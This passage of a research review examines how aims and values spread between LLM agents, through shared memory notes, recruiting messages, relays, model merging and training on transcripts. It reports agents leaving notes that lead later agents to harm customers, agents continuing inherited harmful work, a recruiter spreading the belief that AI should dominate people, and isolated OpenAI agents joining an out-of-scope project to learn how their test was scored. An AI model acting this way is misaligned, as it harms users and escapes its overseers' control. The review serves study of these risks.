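Mining cryptocurrency on a company's spare computers is harmful in itself, while softening an email that the user dictated word for word is wrong in context. When the first agent had ordinary instructions, the later agent never pursued the bad aim. In a bank fraud-desk scenario, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro froze an innocent customer's account in seven of eight runs with either kind of bad instructions, and in none of eight without them.

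The 18% figure is more surprising, because the first agent had to work out for itself both what to do and that a note would help. Neither figure estimates how often this happens in ordinary use, because Das and colleagues searched automatically, for each model and scenario, for instructions that would produce the behaviour. The differences between models therefore partly reflect how well the search went. They claim only that such transmission can happen. They also cite a case outside their experiment, in which an early version of a Claude model left notes for future instances of itself.

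### How long a note lasts

Das and colleagues tested whether an aim would fade by inserting up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents, in ten combinations of model and scenario. In eight combinations, the extra sessions steadily added their own notes. In five of those eight, the later agent still carried out the aim almost every time after all 100 sessions.

The other three faded, and they had the most harmful aims of the ten. In one, an agent added a warning that the earlier note was malicious, and later agents stopped acting on it. In another, an agent in the first unrelated session checked the note against its surroundings and flagged it as suspect. In the third, no agent rejected the note, but it lost its influence as other notes accumulated.

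Each session that reads a note could reject it. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the note would still be active after 100 sessions 37% of the time. With a 5% chance, it would still be active less than 1% of the time. A small difference in how suspicious a note looks could therefore determine whether it lasts. The warning also shows that a correction can spread through the same memory as the mistake.

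A note can also outlast the model that wrote it, and so influence a newer one obliquely. In some of Das and colleagues' scenarios, one model wrote the note and another read it. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the bad aim in one of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written it. In another, the figure rose from two of eight to all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the note. Eight runs are too few to measure any one of these gaps precisely, but the researchers found 12 such cases.

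The researchers explain the pattern by separating success into writing the note and acting on it. Most of the models that read the notes acted on them nearly every time when the researchers put the note directly in their memory, so their low rates came from seldom writing such notes. A test in which a model reads only its own notes can therefore make it look safer than it would be in a team with other models. The experiments with number lists showed a similar gap, with some models better at transmitting a hidden preference than at picking one up.

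### Messages that recruit

Besides leaving notes for other agents to read, an agent can send messages to persuade them. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed one such agent in a team of six working on a software project. Its instructions gave it a belief and a drive to spread it. Another model had refined these instructions over many rounds, based on how well each version spread. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if its own memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

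Concern for whales spread more easily than the belief that AI should dominate people. The second belief took hold in teams of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, but not in teams of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the recruiter could reach only one teammate, the belief seldom spread from that teammate to the rest. Agents with no task or identity of their own were easier to convert, and a brief warning about self-spreading ideas protected agents almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

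A single recruiter converted several agents, whereas overturning a convention usually takes a committed minority. This is probably because an agent in the naming game loses points if it switches before the others do, while an agent that takes up the cause of whales loses nothing if its teammates don't.

### First case, adoption and recovery

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., September 2026) draws on the study of epidemics to propose that bad strategies spread and subside through three processes. "Accidental mutation" occurs when an agent on a legitimate task first comes up with a bad strategy unprompted. Contagion occurs when another agent encounters the strategy and adopts it. Recovery occurs when an agent recognises the problem and stops, or when someone outside resets the agent. All three processes happen in the agents' contexts, without changing their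 weights.

A bad strategy that rarely arises in any one task is likely to arise at least once if there are enough tasks. If each task has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a bad strategy, 10,000 independent tasks have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Whether it then spreads depends on a second number. Let *k* be the average number of agents that an affected agent reaches before it recovers, and *q* the chance that each of them adopts the strategy. The average number of new cases per case is

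*R* = *k* × *q*

If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases, including the original one. If *R* is above 1, it can spread through much of the population. With *k* = 3 and *q* = 0.4, *R* is 1.2. If agents recovered twice as fast and therefore reached half as many others, *R* would be 0.6 and the average outbreak would stop at 2.5 cases. Our earlier equation for agents that can lose a trait has the same kind of threshold.

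Wu and colleagues measured part of this process in 20 scenarios, such as handling refunds or medical privacy. They gave each model an ordinary task, a direct request to do something harmful, or the unfinished work of another agent that was about to do the same harmful thing. In the third case, the only instruction was to continue. The table shows how often each model then caused the harm.

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful work |
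|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The Qwen model is a special case because it had been modified to refuse less, and the researchers had also used it to write the harmful work. The other three models caused harm 30 to 45 percentage points more often when they inherited the work than when someone asked them directly. An agent that seldom invents a bad strategy, and often refuses when asked to follow one, may still continue one that looks like work in progress.

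We cannot estimate *R* from these figures. Each is based on 20 runs, and zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The researchers placed the harmful work directly in the model's context, which may be more persuasive than an ordinary message. They did not measure how often agents pass a strategy on or how often they recover. A run without harm was not necessarily a recovery, because some agents ran out of time.

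The account was partly a response to events at OpenAI. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep isolated from one another found a shared channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside evaluators, found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the channel in the key period quickly joined an unauthorised project, though they recognised it as out of scope.

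### What repeated retelling removes

Agents that pass on a message often reword it, whereas an epidemic model treats every case as the same disease. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this rewording with a version of the telephone game. A copy of Gemini 3 Flash received a text and had to share the important parts with the next copy, which did the same, through 100 relays. The researchers repeated each chain 100 times.

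One experiment used five social media posts about a change of job, each written to express a different emotion. After various numbers of relays, a language model judged which of the five emotions best described the text. At the end of the chain, another copy rewrote the message for a human reader. The table shows how often the original emotion was still the main one.

| Emotion in the original post | After 10 relays | After 100 relays | After rewriting for a person |
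|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Moral disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

Moral disgust almost vanished, and most of the loss came within ten relays. In 61% of the chains that began with disgust, the final text sounded mainly hopeful, and in 33% it sounded mainly anxious. Strong feeling of any kind also faded. For example, the intensity of an ecstatic post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. There was only one post for each emotion, so some of these differences may be due to wording. But if the result holds more widely, an agent's message calling a supplier's treatment of its workers disgusting could reach the tenth agent as a hopeful remark about finding a better supplier.

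Moral reasoning also lost much of its detail. A text on data privacy contained three points of view and a statement that every policy involves trade-offs. After 100 relays, the texts retained fewer than one of the three views on average, and only 59% still mentioned any trade-off. In a news story, hedges were among the first details lost, often at the first relay. Arguments for and against two disputed policies survived about equally well, so the chains did not consistently favour one side.

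A value passed along this way would probably lose its conditions and reasons before its main rule. "Prefer Hill Farm unless its price is much higher, because small farms need steady orders" could soon become "Prefer Hill Farm". Losing the reasons would matter because Kutasov and colleagues found that models behaved well in a wider range of situations when their training explained the reasons for doing so.

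Stored notes avoid much of this loss because agents can read them without rewriting them. In the experiment with 100 unrelated sessions, agents could add to the memory but not delete from it, so the original wording stayed intact. Memory preserves less when agents summarise it. In Liu's study, the effect of the bias fell by 84% when a model condensed the stored answers. The relay experiments and the 84% figure each come from a single model, but these results suggest that a memory file preserves an aim better than a chain of messages.

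### A plan, an aim or a value?

At the bakery, "order from Hill Farm every Monday" is a plan, keeping Hill Farm in business is an aim, and preferring small local suppliers in general is a value. If Hill Farm stops selling flour, an agent with only the plan has no guidance on what to do next. An agent with the aim might buy the farm's eggs instead, and an agent with the value would look for another small local mill.

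Much of the evidence shows that agents pass on plans, rather than values. Das and colleagues also tested later agents in situations where the harmful act was impossible or no longer served its purpose. The agents still attempted it in 32% of runs, compared with 72% when they had the opportunity. An agent that shared the aim would have had good reason to wait, so these attempts look more like following a note.

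Results from Wu and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they cut short the record of inherited work, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in only 6 of 60 runs, and in all six the record ended with a complete action rather than in mid-thought. DeepSeek V4 Flash caused harm in 85% of runs with the full record and in none with the shortened ones. Both models had still received part of the reasoning behind the harmful act, but that alone was not enough to make them finish it.

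The result with values-only instructions does not show that a value passed between agents either. The first agent turned its values into a note about what to do, and the later agent needed only the note. A value can therefore affect the behavior of an agent that never acquires it, much as a shop assistant may follow a rule without knowing what the owner cares about.

The agents that took up the cause of whales probably acquired an aim. In one run, they were assigned to work on a piece of software, but they also set up a project to preserve whale sounds and recorded it in their memory files. But the researchers judged whether agents had converted by what they wrote in those files, and did not test whether the new concern affected unrelated decisions.

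In the July incident, the agents seem to have wanted to pass the same kind of test before they found one another, and the channel seems mostly to have given them a plan. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 wanted to learn how their test was scored, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail.

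The wish to help peers comes closer to a value. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own task to get information for the group, occasionally after pressure from others. They could hardly have shown this wish while isolated, so its appearance does not prove that they learned it from one another. Many were copies of the same model, and the channel may have brought out a tendency already in their weights.

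Deleting a note should end its influence, unless a developer has trained a model on the records. However, *Always-On Agents* warns that the deletion has to reach every copy that other agents made from the note. A plan is easier to find in those copies than a value, because a plan names a particular act.

Researchers would have to give the later agent a choice that the note never mentioned to show that the note had passed on a value. For instance, they could have the agent read a note saying that one folder was dangerous, then test whether it also deletes a harmless folder that the first agent had never seen. Das and colleagues tied each scenario to a single act fixed in advance, so their results cannot show whether a note passed on a value.

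## Does merging models pass on values as bacteria pass on genes?

In model merging, a developer combines the weights of two or more trained models into one model, with no further training and no messages between them. We classed merging as vertical transmission with several parents. But the models are often contemporaries, and a developer can use one to alter another, so merging can also be compared to gene exchange between bacteria.

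A bacterium gets most of its genes from the cell that divided to produce it. It can also pick up loose DNA from its surroundings, receive DNA that a virus carried from another cell, or acquire it through direct contact with another bacterium. Biologists call this horizontal gene transfer, and it is the main way antibiotic resistance spreads among bacteria. The recipient keeps its other genes and passes the new one to its descendants. The gene can arrive whole and come from a distantly related species. Merging would be a close match only if it could also transfer a value whole and between distantly related models.

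### Adding and averaging weights

The simplest merge averages two models weight by weight. A more flexible method uses task vectors, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* introduced in 2022. A task vector, τ, is the list of changes that fine-tuning made to a base model:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. To merge several fine-tuned models, a developer scales their task vectors and adds them to the base:

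θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

With two models and both λs set to 0.5, the merge is a plain average. The λs can also add up to more than 1, which amplifies the changes.

Two task vectors may push the same weight in opposite directions. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to settle such conflicts. Suppose one developer fine-tunes a base model to refuse harmful requests, and another fine-tunes the same base to give frank feedback. The table shows invented changes to three weights.

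| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing model | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Frank model | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Plain average | +0.35 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| TIES | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

TIES first resets the smallest changes in each model to zero, which here are the two changes of 0.1. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction, ignoring zeros. For weight 2, −0.5 outweighs +0.3, so TIES discards the frank model's change. Yadav and colleagues found that individual models performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their changes.

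### Why the parents must be relatives

Averaging two models' weights makes sense only if each weight does a similar job in both. Suppose two small networks each have one unit that responds to flattery and one that responds to danger, but in swapped positions. Both networks work because each one's later connections fit its own arrangement. Averaging them position by position would combine each network's flattery unit with the other's danger unit.

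Models fine-tuned from the same base share the early part of their training, so their units mostly still line up. Yadav and colleagues cite research reporting that averaging models without this shared history can cause a catastrophic loss of accuracy. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a remedy called Git Re-Basin, which reorders one network's units to match the other's before averaging.

In practice, developers usually merge close relatives. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, note that merging weights limits them to fine-tuned descendants of one base model. A Llama model therefore can't normally acquire a value from a Qwen model by merging, whereas a bacterium can acquire a gene from another species. (Shared initial weights also helped models pass on preferences through lists of numbers, but there some transfer occurred without them.)

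### Which dispositions survive?

Early researchers studied whether merging would damage safety training. Hammoud and colleagues (2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe.

Merging can also restore safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) merged Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance with the weight changes from alignment training. The merged models were much safer and lost little or none of their expertise. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning restored some of the safety lost in fine-tuning.

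The choice of ancestor matters, though. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their base models. Scores on a test of toxic writing fell towards those of the base models, which had no safety training, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. Blending therefore reduced the models' restraint more than their knowledge.

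In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) measured how much misalignment survives merging. They used adapters, small sets of extra weights, that other researchers had trained on bad medical or financial advice. Each adapter also made its model misaligned on unrelated questions. Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter with either the financial one or a harmless one scaled to the same size. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained. Where both adapters were misaligned, 100% means the weighted average of their misalignment rates.

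| Partner's share of the merge | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

When both parent models had the same disposition, the merged model kept most of it, even though the parents had learned it from different subjects. When one parent was a harmless model, an equal merge kept only about 1% of the disposition, far less than the half that simple dilution would predict.

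This need not contradict Hammoud and colleagues, because the outcome depends on the size of each model's changes and on what researchers measure. Merging removed less of the narrow habit of giving bad medical advice than of the broad misalignment. When the harmless model made up 40% of the Qwen merge, 37% of the narrow habit remained but only 10% of the broad misalignment. A developer who tested only for broad misalignment could therefore approve a model that still gave dangerous medical advice.

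These results come from adapters, and Zhou and Rodolà did not test merges of complete models. An AI judge scored the answers, though it agreed with a human on 90% of a sample of 62. The tests measured what the models wrote in reply to questions, not what they did as agents.

Merging may also fail to produce a disposition that depends on learning two things together. In a second experiment, Zhou and Rodolà used models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A model trained on two such tasks together succeeded in 23.7% of cases at finding a word that the other model was hiding. Models trained on only one of the tasks succeeded in at most 9.5%, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%. Finding a hidden word is a skill, but a value that arises only from combined training might be equally hard to produce by merging separately trained models.

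### Equal shares, unequal influence

Setting both λs to 0.5 does not give the parents equal influence. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale, and another to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then merged the two in equal shares.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests not refused |
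|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Midpoint of the parents | 38.9% | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| Plain average of weights | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

The merged models inherited nearly all of one parent's tendency to refuse and almost none of the other's ability to grade harm. The changes that training had made to the two parents hardly opposed each other, since their directions were almost unrelated. But the refusing parent had trained on about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the other, and its changes were four to five times as large in every layer, a ratio that averaging preserved.

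Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusing parent on 9,000 examples. The plain average still graded only 10.5% of requests correctly and refused 58.8% of the harmful ones, so the amount of data was not the whole explanation. A variant of TIES that also drops changes at random graded 20.0% of requests correctly, the best of any merge, but refused only 29.2% of the harmful ones.

This result comes from one pair of dispositions in one small model, and grading harm is more a skill than a value. But it suggests that a heavily trained blunt rule could displace a subtler judgment, even if the developer meant to mix the two equally.

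Personality traits follow λ more closely. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 dialogues for each of ten traits, such as high or low agreeableness. They then multiplied each task vector by a λ from 0.1 to 2 and added it to the original model. A GPT model scored the merged models' interview answers on a five-point scale. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, and the correlation between λ and score was above 0.9.

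Control was looser when they added five traits at once. The average correlation fell to between 0.58 and 0.65, depending on the merging method, while describing the traits in the prompt gave 0.83. The narrower range of strengths, 0.1 to 0.4, may explain part of the drop. When the researchers instead analysed the wording of the models' self-descriptions, the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.30, which suggests that a trait can show up more clearly in interview answers than in other writing.

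### What a search over merges selects

Developers used to choose the λs largely by intuition. Akiba and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, which tries many mixtures and generates new candidates from the best ones. The parent models were a Japanese-language model and two English maths models, all descended from Mistral 7B.

A candidate's fitness was its accuracy on 1,069 maths problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was correct and the reasoning was in Japanese. After 1,000 trials, the best merge solved 52.0% of a separate set of problems, compared with 30.0% for the best parent. A TIES merge of the same three models, made without the search, solved 4.4%.

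This search selected for mathematics and Japanese, but not for any value. If the winning mixture had also made the model more sycophantic, the search would not have detected it. A value could therefore spread because it came with a useful skill, much as a neutral gene can spread because it is next to a beneficial one.

### Mixed paint

Bacteria pass on a gene whole or not at all, whereas Akiba and colleagues compare their kind of merging to mixing colours, so that red and blue make purple. Many nineteenth-century naturalists, including Charles Darwin, thought heredity worked similarly. Under this theory, called blending inheritance, a child is halfway between its parents.

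The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a famous objection in the 1860s: a useful new trait would be diluted away before natural selection could spread it. Fisher, in *The Nature of Inheritance*, a chapter published in 1930, set out the mathematics. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which two parents differ from the population's average, and let *V* be the variance, which is the average squared difference. The child differs from the average by (*x* + *y*)/2. If the parents are independent, the variance among children is

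*V*′ = (*V* + *V*)/4 = *V*/2

For example, suppose half of a group of models flatter users in every answer and half never do. The average is 50%, and every model is 50 points away from it, so the variance is 2,500. If developers merge random pairs and each merged model flatters at the average of its parents' rates, a quarter of the new models always flatter, a quarter never do and half flatter in 50% of answers. The average is still 50%, but the variance has halved to 1,250. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of the original variance would remain. Merging more models at once reduces the variance faster, since averaging *k* independent parents divides it by *k*.

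Genes avoid this loss because a child receives one version of a gene or the other, and can pass it on unaltered even if the child's own appearance is intermediate. Fisher calculated that chance alone would take about 1.4*n* generations to halve the variance in a population of *n* individuals, or about 1.4 million generations for a population of a million.

A developer could offset the loss by using larger λs. If both are about 0.71 instead of 0.5, the variance stays constant, but the models' average distance from the base grows by 41% per generation. Sun and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well once the strengths of their combined vectors totaled more than 2. If the same limit applied here, repeated merging would exceed it in the third generation.

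Whether a merged model has blended values also depends on how closely one looks. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* gives the example of colonised peoples who combined their own religion with Christianity. The result looks like a blend, but each belief in it may have come whole from one source. Similarly, a merged model that refuses half of all borderline requests might refuse each one half the time, or always refuse those about drugs and never those about weapons. An average score would not distinguish the two, so researchers should report results for each question.

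### Does sparse merging escape?

For single weights, sparse merging avoids the objection. TIES, for example, often takes a weight's change whole from one parent. If the parents' changes are independent and follow the same bell curve, choosing a direction for each weight leaves the variance of the changes at about 1.2 times its original level rather than half, even without trimming.

The evidence on behaviour suggests the opposite. When a harmless model made up 10% of the merge, a plain merge retained 85% of the broad misalignment in Qwen, but TIES retained only 48%. In Llama, the figures were 63% and 39%. In an equal merge, almost none of the misalignment survived under any of the five methods that Zhou and Rodolà tested.

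The reason may be that a disposition depends on many weights. Zhou and Rodolà removed parts of the misaligned adapters' changes without merging them. Keeping the largest quarter of the changes preserved 74% of the broad misalignment in Qwen and 57% in Llama, but keeping a random half preserved only 1% in either model. A child that received each weight whole from one parent or the other at random would therefore probably show neither parent's disposition, because a value could pass as a gene does only if all the important changes arrived together.

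In Choudhary's experiment, TIES did produce a child that closely resembled one parent, the one with the larger changes. But a trait that always prevailed in this way would soon be universal, so the population would still lose its variety, through bias instead of blending.

Adding a whole task vector to an existing model is closer to horizontal gene transfer. Sun and colleagues added personality vectors to a Korean version of Llama 3.1, and the traits carried over. But they scaled the Korean model's own changes to Llama's weights down to 0.6 times their size to make room for the vectors, whereas a bacterium does not have to weaken all its other genes to accept a new one. An unmerged adapter is a better match because it leaves the original weights unchanged and can be removed. Many bacteria similarly carry some genes on plasmids, small loops of DNA that they can gain or lose.

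Developers can also stack whole layers from different models, which avoids averaging and does not require a common base, but unaltered layers may not work well together. On Akiba's maths test, a stacked model scored zero without a search and 36.4% with one, modestly better than its best parent.

### Like the interbreeding of relatives?

Merging models is more like interbreeding among relatives than gene transfer between bacteria in one respect, since both merging and interbreeding among relatives require common ancestry. This comparison also explains why two misaligned parents passed on so much of their misalignment. Relatives tend to carry the same traits, and averaging preserves whatever they share.

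Fisher's formula covers this case too. If *r* is the correlation between the two parents, the variance among children is

*V*′ = *V*(1 + *r*)/2

With *r* = 0.5, each generation keeps three-quarters of the variance instead of half, so the variance halves in about 2.4 generations. If developers merge models only within families, models in the same family should become more alike, but the Llama and Qwen families can remain as different as before. Bacteria, by contrast, can transfer genes between species.

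The comparison with breeding fails in other ways. Human siblings differ because each receives a different selection of their parents' genes, but repeating a merge with the same models and settings normally gives the same result. Some models of human culture keep blending but let children vary. *How subcultures emerge* describes one in which a child's trait is scattered at random around the average of its parents. For merged models, further fine-tuning could supply that scatter. If it adds a variance of *η*² in each generation, the total settles where

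*V* = *V*/2 + *η*², or *V* = 2*η*²

At that level, half the variance is new in each generation, a quarter is one generation old, and an eighth is two generations old. In a family of models that developers repeatedly merge and fine-tune, most of the differences in values would therefore be recent. A developer looking for the source of an unusual value in one of these models should start with the model's latest rounds of fine-tuning.

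## Can values picked up at run time reach later generations?

Merging combines what is already in the parents' weights. Values that an agent picks up from its peers are only in its context, so a later model can inherit them only if they enter that model's training data or written instructions that it follows.

### Three routes to the next generation

The most direct route is training on transcripts, the records of what agents wrote and did. Suppose a team of purchasing agents comes to favour small suppliers through discussion, and the developer trains the next model on the team's most profitable sessions. The preference could then enter the new model's weights.

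Developers already train models on transcripts. In reinforcement learning, a model's own attempts are the training data. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also describes models that generate and score their own training examples. The WildChat experiment documented conversations shaping later models: student models trained on people's chats with GPT-3.5 became more neutral about immigration. But GPT-3.5 probably had that neutrality in its weights before the chats began. None of these examples shows agents picking up a value from one another and then passing it on to later models.

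Agents' public output can also end up in a training corpus. After the July incident at OpenAI, investigators published parts of the agents' reasoning. The economist Sylvain Chassang quotes some of them in *Interactive Alignment* (2026), a paper on populations of agents. One agent noted that an exploit was out of scope but concluded that it should continue because its peers were doing it. Another called similar conduct unethical and refused. Any developer who trains on web text could now collect both passages. Only a training experiment could show whether these passages had changed a later model.

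The third route is a set of written principles that agents revise and pass on. The clearest example is a simulation in the same paper. Similarly, in the July incident, an agent gave a newcomer a dossier that included a mistaken idea of how their task was scored, and later agents accepted it. But the dossier contained findings and a plan rather than principles, and there is no sign that it reached any model's weights.

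### What a fresh session undoes

A reset returns an ordinary agent to its baseline, but Lin and colleagues point out that an agent that rewrites its own memory or trains on its own experience has no fixed baseline to return to. They add that a developer can't precisely undo a change in weights, so run-time influence is hardest to remove once training has written it into the weights.

Suppose 1% of sessions start with some trait, and it spreads to 80% of agents during a long run. If nothing is stored, the next run starts at 1% again. If the developer trains the next model on the transcripts and this retains 5% of the gain, the next generation starts at

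1% + 0.05 × (80% − 1%) = 4.95%

If a trait reaches 80% in every run and training always retains 5% of the gain, the trait starts at 8.7% in the third generation, 30% in the tenth and 50% in the twentieth. It also reaches 80% sooner in each successive run. With one contact per round and an advantage of 0.2, it takes 32 rounds to reach 80% from 1%, but only 23 from 5%.

Post-training may counteract this increase. If it also removes half of each generation's inherited share above 1%, the starting share never rises above about 8%. A trait can therefore come to dominate every run and still be rare at the start of each one.

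The choice of transcripts matters too. Suppose 80% of agents admit it when they fail a task, and the developer's quality filter is half as likely to keep their sessions as those of other agents. Only 67% of the training transcripts will then show this honesty, although nobody meant to select against it.

### Selection or transmission?

A population's average can change because some members leave more successors (selection) or because successors differ from those they learned from (biased transmission). Suppose agents give away 50% of their resources on average. Half of them survive into the next generation, and these survivors give 54% on average. New agents who learn from the survivors make up the other half and give 58% on average. The new population average is 56%. Selection accounts for four points of the rise, and biased transmission for the other two.

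Transmission can change a trait without any selection. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran telephone-game chains like those of Ghafouri and Ferrara, in which no copy has more successors than another. They compared each text's properties at the start and after 50 relays. A property has a strong "attractor" if its starting level makes little difference to its final level. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, and open-ended instructions led to stronger attractors than a request to rephrase. These are properties of texts rather than values, but a principle that agents keep rewriting could drift in the same way.

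Separating the two effects requires a population that copies with errors but has no selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a population as a neutral version of its market. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their instructions. In two of the markets, agents could go bankrupt, and each bankrupt agent was replaced by one with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's instructions. In the neutral version, the program replaced two random agents per round and chose at random which agents' instructions to copy. The table shows averages over ten runs.

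| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the first market, with selection, and by 29 points without it. Selection may therefore not explain the whole 57-point rise, although with ten runs the 29-point rise could be chance.

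In the second market, accuracy collapsed even though wrong answers carried no penalty. Working through a problem takes tokens, so selection for short answers also selected for bad ones. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done, so they could not have been gaming the rule. Accuracy is not a value, but a value could disappear in the same way. If warning a user about a risk takes extra words, a market that charges by the word will favour agents that leave the warning out.

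### Cooperation over many generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment on values over many generations. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, which receives twice that amount. Everyone gains if all are generous, but each agent does better by keeping what it has. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

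Cooperation grew in three of the five groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell in all five GPT-4o groups. Results varied among the Gemini 1.5 Flash groups, and in several of them cooperation collapsed after a promising start. The three successful Claude groups began with average donations of 50–54%, and the other two with 44% and 47%, so a small initial difference may have decided the outcome.

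New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes therefore could not rule out that the changes came from bias in how new agents rewrote what they learned, rather than from the success of generous agents. Several newer generations of these models have also been released since.

Later experiments with newer models used different games, so they extend the earlier work rather than replicate it. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In simulated populations of 12, successful types multiplied but strategies were not rewritten, so only selection and chance could change the mix.

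When the three types started out equally common, the aggressive type took over in 2–27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33% expected by chance. Selection therefore worked against aggression. But when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves were errors, the aggressive type took over in 52–77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance, so cooperation had lost most of its advantage. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, so GPT-4o's poor results in the older game don't predict how its successors will behave.

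Group size also matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who could each choose one of three models and tell it to be selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy others whose assistants earned more, and occasionally switched at random. Without selection, the random switches would keep the public-spirited share at 50%.

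| Game | Public-spirited, groups of 4 | Public-spirited, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% |

Groups of four sometimes consist entirely of public-spirited agents by chance, and those groups do so well that others copy them. This very rarely happens in groups of 64. *CoopEval* (2026) also found selection against cooperation. Recent models mostly defected when the game had no mechanism to sustain cooperation. As the population adapted, more cooperative models such as GPT-4o disappeared and everyone's payoffs fell.

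### The farming game

In these games, cooperative agents at least benefit one another. Chassang studied a harder case, a value that benefits people but only disadvantages the agents that have it.

The simulation had 100 farms, each run by an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and a written constitution. Half of the farms grew barley and half grew hops. Each of the 100 rounds worked like this:

1. Each agent chooses a seed to plant.
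2. Barley and hops farms meet in pairs. Each agent reads the other's constitution and decides whether to trade. If both agree, they make beer.
3. Each agent decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion.
4. Each agent revises its constitution in light of the round. With a probability of 25%, one of the constitution's ten slots is first rewritten from scratch.
5. Forty farms die. The more a farm has invested, the likelier it is to win a replacement farm, which inherits its constitution.

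Chassang ran the game ten times with each of four starting constitutions. All four required agents to give humans at least half of their beer, though the last allowed 30% when a partner had not committed to sharing.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total given to humans | Total produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruism | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuses partners who don't commit to giving 40% | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
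| Also refuses partners who aren't selective about their own partners | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| As above, but relaxes its refusals when the average farm gives 40% or less | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Simple altruism faded quickly. Enforcement only delayed the decline. Over the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions gave only about 6%. The strictest rule also blocked so many trades that humans received hardly more beer than under the simpler one. The flexible rule did best throughout, but sharing still declined under it. The ranking was the same in ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

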